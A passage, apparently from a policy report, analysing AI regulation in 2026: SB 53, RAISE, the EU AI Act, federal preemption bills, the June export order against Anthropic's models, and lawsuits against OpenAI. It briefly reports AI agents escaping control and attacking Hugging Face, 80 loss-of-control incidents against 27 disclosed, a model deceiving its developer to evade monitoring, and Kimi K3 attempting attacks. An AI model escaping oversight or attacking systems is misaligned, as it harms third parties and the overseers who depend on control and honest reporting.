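California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

California law requires large AI developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. According to the analysis, the law sets no particular standard, so developers only have to explain whether and how they manage these risks.

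Under California's SB 53, a developer must publish a report on a new model's abilities and intended uses before releasing it. Large developers must include the results of their risk assessments. According to Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law*, developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public is in imminent danger. The forum post *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* adds that large developers must regularly send the office a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

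Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that breaks its own published framework can therefore face a penalty, which was not true of the earlier voluntary pledges. But the company still writes the framework and can change it. In February, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, the law required it only to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

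*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, defends this modest approach. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench bad policies, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence that lawmakers can use later. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* also favors disclosure over approval before release, because disclosure leaves developers free to experiment.

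SB 53 is weak on verification because the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply (ARI, *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard*, 2025). It has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Even Governor Gavin Newsom said the law "does a little, not enough".

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty under SB 53 to report the attack on Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt.

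Outsiders cannot yet judge how well the reporting works. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, exempts incident reports from California's public records law, and the emergency office will not publish its first anonymised summary until 2027.

### New York and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to resemble SB 53, but it gives developers less time to report incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The Illinois legislature passed a similar bill, SB 315, in May 2026.

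The EU's rules for models with systemic risk go further, because developers must reduce serious risks as well as describe them.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement powers from August 2026 |
| Coverage | Models above 10²⁶ calculations; extra duties for companies with revenue above $500 million | Large developers, defined in much the same way | Models presumed risky above 10²⁵ calculations, whatever the company's revenue |
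| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models | Much the same | Test the model, including with simulated attacks; reduce serious risks; keep the model secure |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

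A company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in $1 million in less than an hour. The maximum EU fine for that company would be $300 million. The European Commission can also order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, which may worry a developer more than any fine.

Enforcement has barely started. By early December 2026, California had apparently not penalised anyone under SB 53, and the European Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months.

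### Washington and the states

Congress can pre-empt, or override, state AI laws by passing a federal one. It has not passed a comprehensive AI law, so state laws remain in force unless a court blocks them.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal money from states that kept them. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move of this kind since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right that a presidential order cannot repeal a state law, but a federal agency can sometimes override one if Congress has given it the authority.

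In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. In return, it would have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports. House Democrats rejected the bill within hours, and labour unions and consumer advocates objected to it. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The audits would have provided the checks that SB 53 lacks, but the freeze would probably have suspended SB 53.

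Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, in September 2026. It would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine Reason objects, in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), that the bill would cover existing systems. Triggers based on ability are usually hard to define, because a narrow definition may miss a dangerous system and a broad one may include ordinary products. In November, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

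Neither proposal had become law by early December. Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse and must be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. According to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), the patchwork of state laws will probably survive, but a federal standard has become more likely. Any such law would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

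### The June 2026 order

The federal government showed in June 2026 that it could act against a developer without a new law. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 a week later.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person could use either model, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

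The government was reacting to the Amazon report about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic said weaker models could do the same work and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also found that the abilities in the report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge.

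On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the restrictions by allowing certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5. He lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to Sobhan, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. Lutnick could restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke these commitments.

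OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as an "ad hoc regulatory environment".

The episode shows how quickly a government can act against a hosted model. Commerce intervened three days after the release, and the models became unavailable almost immediately afterwards. By comparison, Ofcom had not reached even a provisional finding on X nine months after opening its investigation. If Fable 5 had given criminals a new way to attack hospitals, a fast order could have prevented a lot of harm.

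The order was also far broader than its purpose required. The government wanted to keep foreigners from misusing the model's hacking abilities, but the order also ended access for American teachers and accountants. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) note in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* that up to 70% of technical staff at leading American labs were born abroad. Many may since have become citizens, but the order probably still kept some of Anthropic's engineers from using their own product.

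Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that the order pushed foreign customers towards Chinese models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that anyone could download it. Graylin and Rosenwasser are probably right about the marketing, though Z.ai must have trained the model long before the order. They also report that Chinese open-weight models reached about 61% of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models. The figure was below 2% in late 2024, and an order that lasted 18 days is unlikely to have caused most of that growth. Their claim that the order damaged trust is more convincing. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch".

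The legal basis was doubtful. Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department often sends such letters about chip sales to particular customers in China. It had never used one to cut off every foreign person.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a rule about goods that might reach foreign military intelligence services. That rule names specific countries, such as China and Russia, but Commerce stretched it to cover a user in Canada.

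The department also treated the use of a model over the internet as an export, although it had stated in published opinions since 2009 that remote access generally was not an export. Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act, which suggests that many lawmakers thought the department did not already have the power to control remote access.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court on 23 June to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The court never decided whether Commerce had the power it claimed.

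The secrecy made the order harder to trust. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, and Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling the company out. No public evidence settles this, but a published rule with a clear test would have given people less reason for suspicion. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions in a LinkedIn post cited by CyberScoop. But he wrote that the administration's AI policy mistakes over the past two years showed "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

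Several critics nevertheless want the government to be able to block dangerous models. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that licensing may be necessary but calls this decision arbitrary, because the government had set no danger threshold and run no formal test. Anthropic also says officials should be able to stop unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

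### Suing after the harm

A government can also sue under general laws after harm occurs. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because of the company's poor security practices.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), California's suit against OpenAI relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, which covers conduct that interferes with the rights of a whole community. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices. It says the company admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

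According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman said the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major developer has identified. He pointed to OpenAI's published technical reports and strengthened safeguards. OpenAI also says the incident did not affect its customers' data. These points may influence what a court orders, but they do not explain the gap between 80 and 27.

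The gap also shows why investigators need legal powers. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September, whereas journalists and researchers could read only what the company chose to publish.

Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. He also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities, and the total depends on what counts as a violation. The penalty would be about $265,000 (53 × 2 × $2,500) if the court counted only the 53 or so undisclosed incidents, but $5 billion if it counted a million misled users.

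General laws are useful here because lawmakers did not have to predict that AI agents would break into another company. But no statute specifies how securely a developer must isolate an agent during a test, and a case can take years. If the state wins, OpenAI will bear more of the cost of its experiments. The California Attorney General's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from these experiments.

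Other states are using similar laws. In June, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that ChatGPT encourages self-harm and violence. After the Hugging Face attack, a group of attorneys general told OpenAI that it might have broken consumer protection and privacy laws, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

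The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in October. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The FTC does not need an AI law because it can act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

Deception cases give voluntary commitments some force, because a company that advertises safeguards it does not have may be deceiving its customers. The same cases also give a cautious lawyer a reason to recommend promising less. SB 53 partly solves this problem by requiring large developers to publish a framework.

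### Developers in other countries

A state or country has the most power over companies that do business there. The EU's rules cover any developer that offers a model in Europe, and the Commission can exclude a developer that refuses to comply. But that would not remove weights that people have already downloaded. SB 53 may miss foreign models because a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 falls well below the law's threshold.

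Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that American policy should concentrate on wrongful conduct. Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, was accused of conduct involving fraudulent access to American models and smuggled chips, which could be wrongful whether or not the company published its weights. This approach is easier to defend than a restriction on open weights, but it does little about misuse of a model whose developer broke no rules.

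Graylin and Rosenwasser report that companies in China must pass a security assessment and register a model before offering it to the public, and that more than 700 large models had completed this process by the end of 2025. They reasonably conclude that review before release can coexist with a fast-moving industry. But much of the Chinese system concerns political content. British and American testers found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so the process evidently does not guarantee protection against hackers.

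### Expertise, capture and cost

Regulators need to understand the models as well as the companies do, and few people have that knowledge. California's incident reports go to an office known mostly for handling wildfires and earthquakes. Federal officials issued the June order before comparing the model with its competitors, although the government had specialists at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Those specialists later tested Fable 5's safeguards and approved of them.

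Experts often move between government, research and industry. Among the contributors to *Trust but Verify*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, Dean Ball has joined OpenAI, and Michael Chen now works at the California emergency office. Such moves would make it hard to staff a regulator with people who have no connection to the companies it supervises, though they do not show that the contributors' advice was biased.

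That closeness can lead to capture, in which an agency starts to serve the industry it regulates. A company can also use regulation against its competitors. The law professor Nita Farahany notes that some proposals may protect profitable business models more than they protect the public. Limits on open weights, for example, could have helped OpenAI in the years when it released no open-weight models.

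Compliance costs can have the same effect without any lobbying. Suppose testing, paperwork and lawyers cost $5 million a year whatever the size of the company. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with sales of $10 billion, but 10% for one with sales of $50 million. SB 53 reduces this problem by limiting its most demanding duties to companies with revenue above $500 million. But this exemption means a start-up with $3 billion from investors and no product to sell could train a very powerful model without having to publish a safety framework.

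### Are model weights speech?

In the United States, rules for developers must also comply with the First Amendment. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which block speech before it is published. Requiring a licence to publish model weights could be a prior restraint if weights count as speech.

In 2000, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment covers source code because people use it to exchange ideas about programming. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that model weights are different because they mainly give instructions to a machine. Another essay in Lawfare, an online legal publication, argues instead that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because they are models of human expression.

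Rozenshtein's argument is stronger for the weights than for the model's answers. People can learn how a program works by reading its source code, but nobody learns an idea by reading billions of weights. The answers are harder to classify because users read them and may have a right to receive them. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* points out that ChatGPT may name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at OpenAI disagrees. That answer is hard to describe as the company's opinion.

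Restrictions on releasing a model can still raise First Amendment problems even if its weights are not speech. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights, but they still treat limits on open release or API access as a form of prior restraint. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers the status of weights unclear and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

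The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor had to decide quickly, go to court to keep a film off the screen and prove that the law did not protect the film. The June order met none of these conditions. Commerce set no deadline for a final decision, gave few reasons and left it to a customer to sue. A better law could require the government to present its evidence to a judge within days, in private if disclosing it would help attackers.

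Disclosure rules are less restrictive, but they can also raise free-speech problems. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social networks report how they define and moderate hate speech and misinformation. SB 53 is probably safer from a legal challenge because it requires disclosures about physical dangers and security practices, which are closer to the warnings that makers of other products have to provide.

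### Companies that would not volunteer

Despite these limits, only law can bind a company that refuses to make a promise or withdraws one. In the earlier example of five developers, four refused a harmful request and users went to the fifth. A law that applied to all five could change that, unlike a voluntary commitment by the first four.

Some developers want such a law. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that in June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed mandatory testing before release and giving the government power to block unsafe models. His company would benefit if its competitors had to pay for safeguards that it already has, which is a reason to examine the details of his proposal closely. But without such a law, careful developers would keep losing business to careless ones.

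The law also has to make carelessness cost a developer more than it gains. In the earlier payoff table, a developer gained $1 billion a year by relaxing its safeguards while its competitor kept them. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation is $1 million. The EU's maximum fine would be $240 million, or 3% of the careless developer's $8 billion in sales, so the developer would still profit from relaxing its safeguards. An order to withdraw the model from the market, by contrast, would cost the developer the sales themselves.
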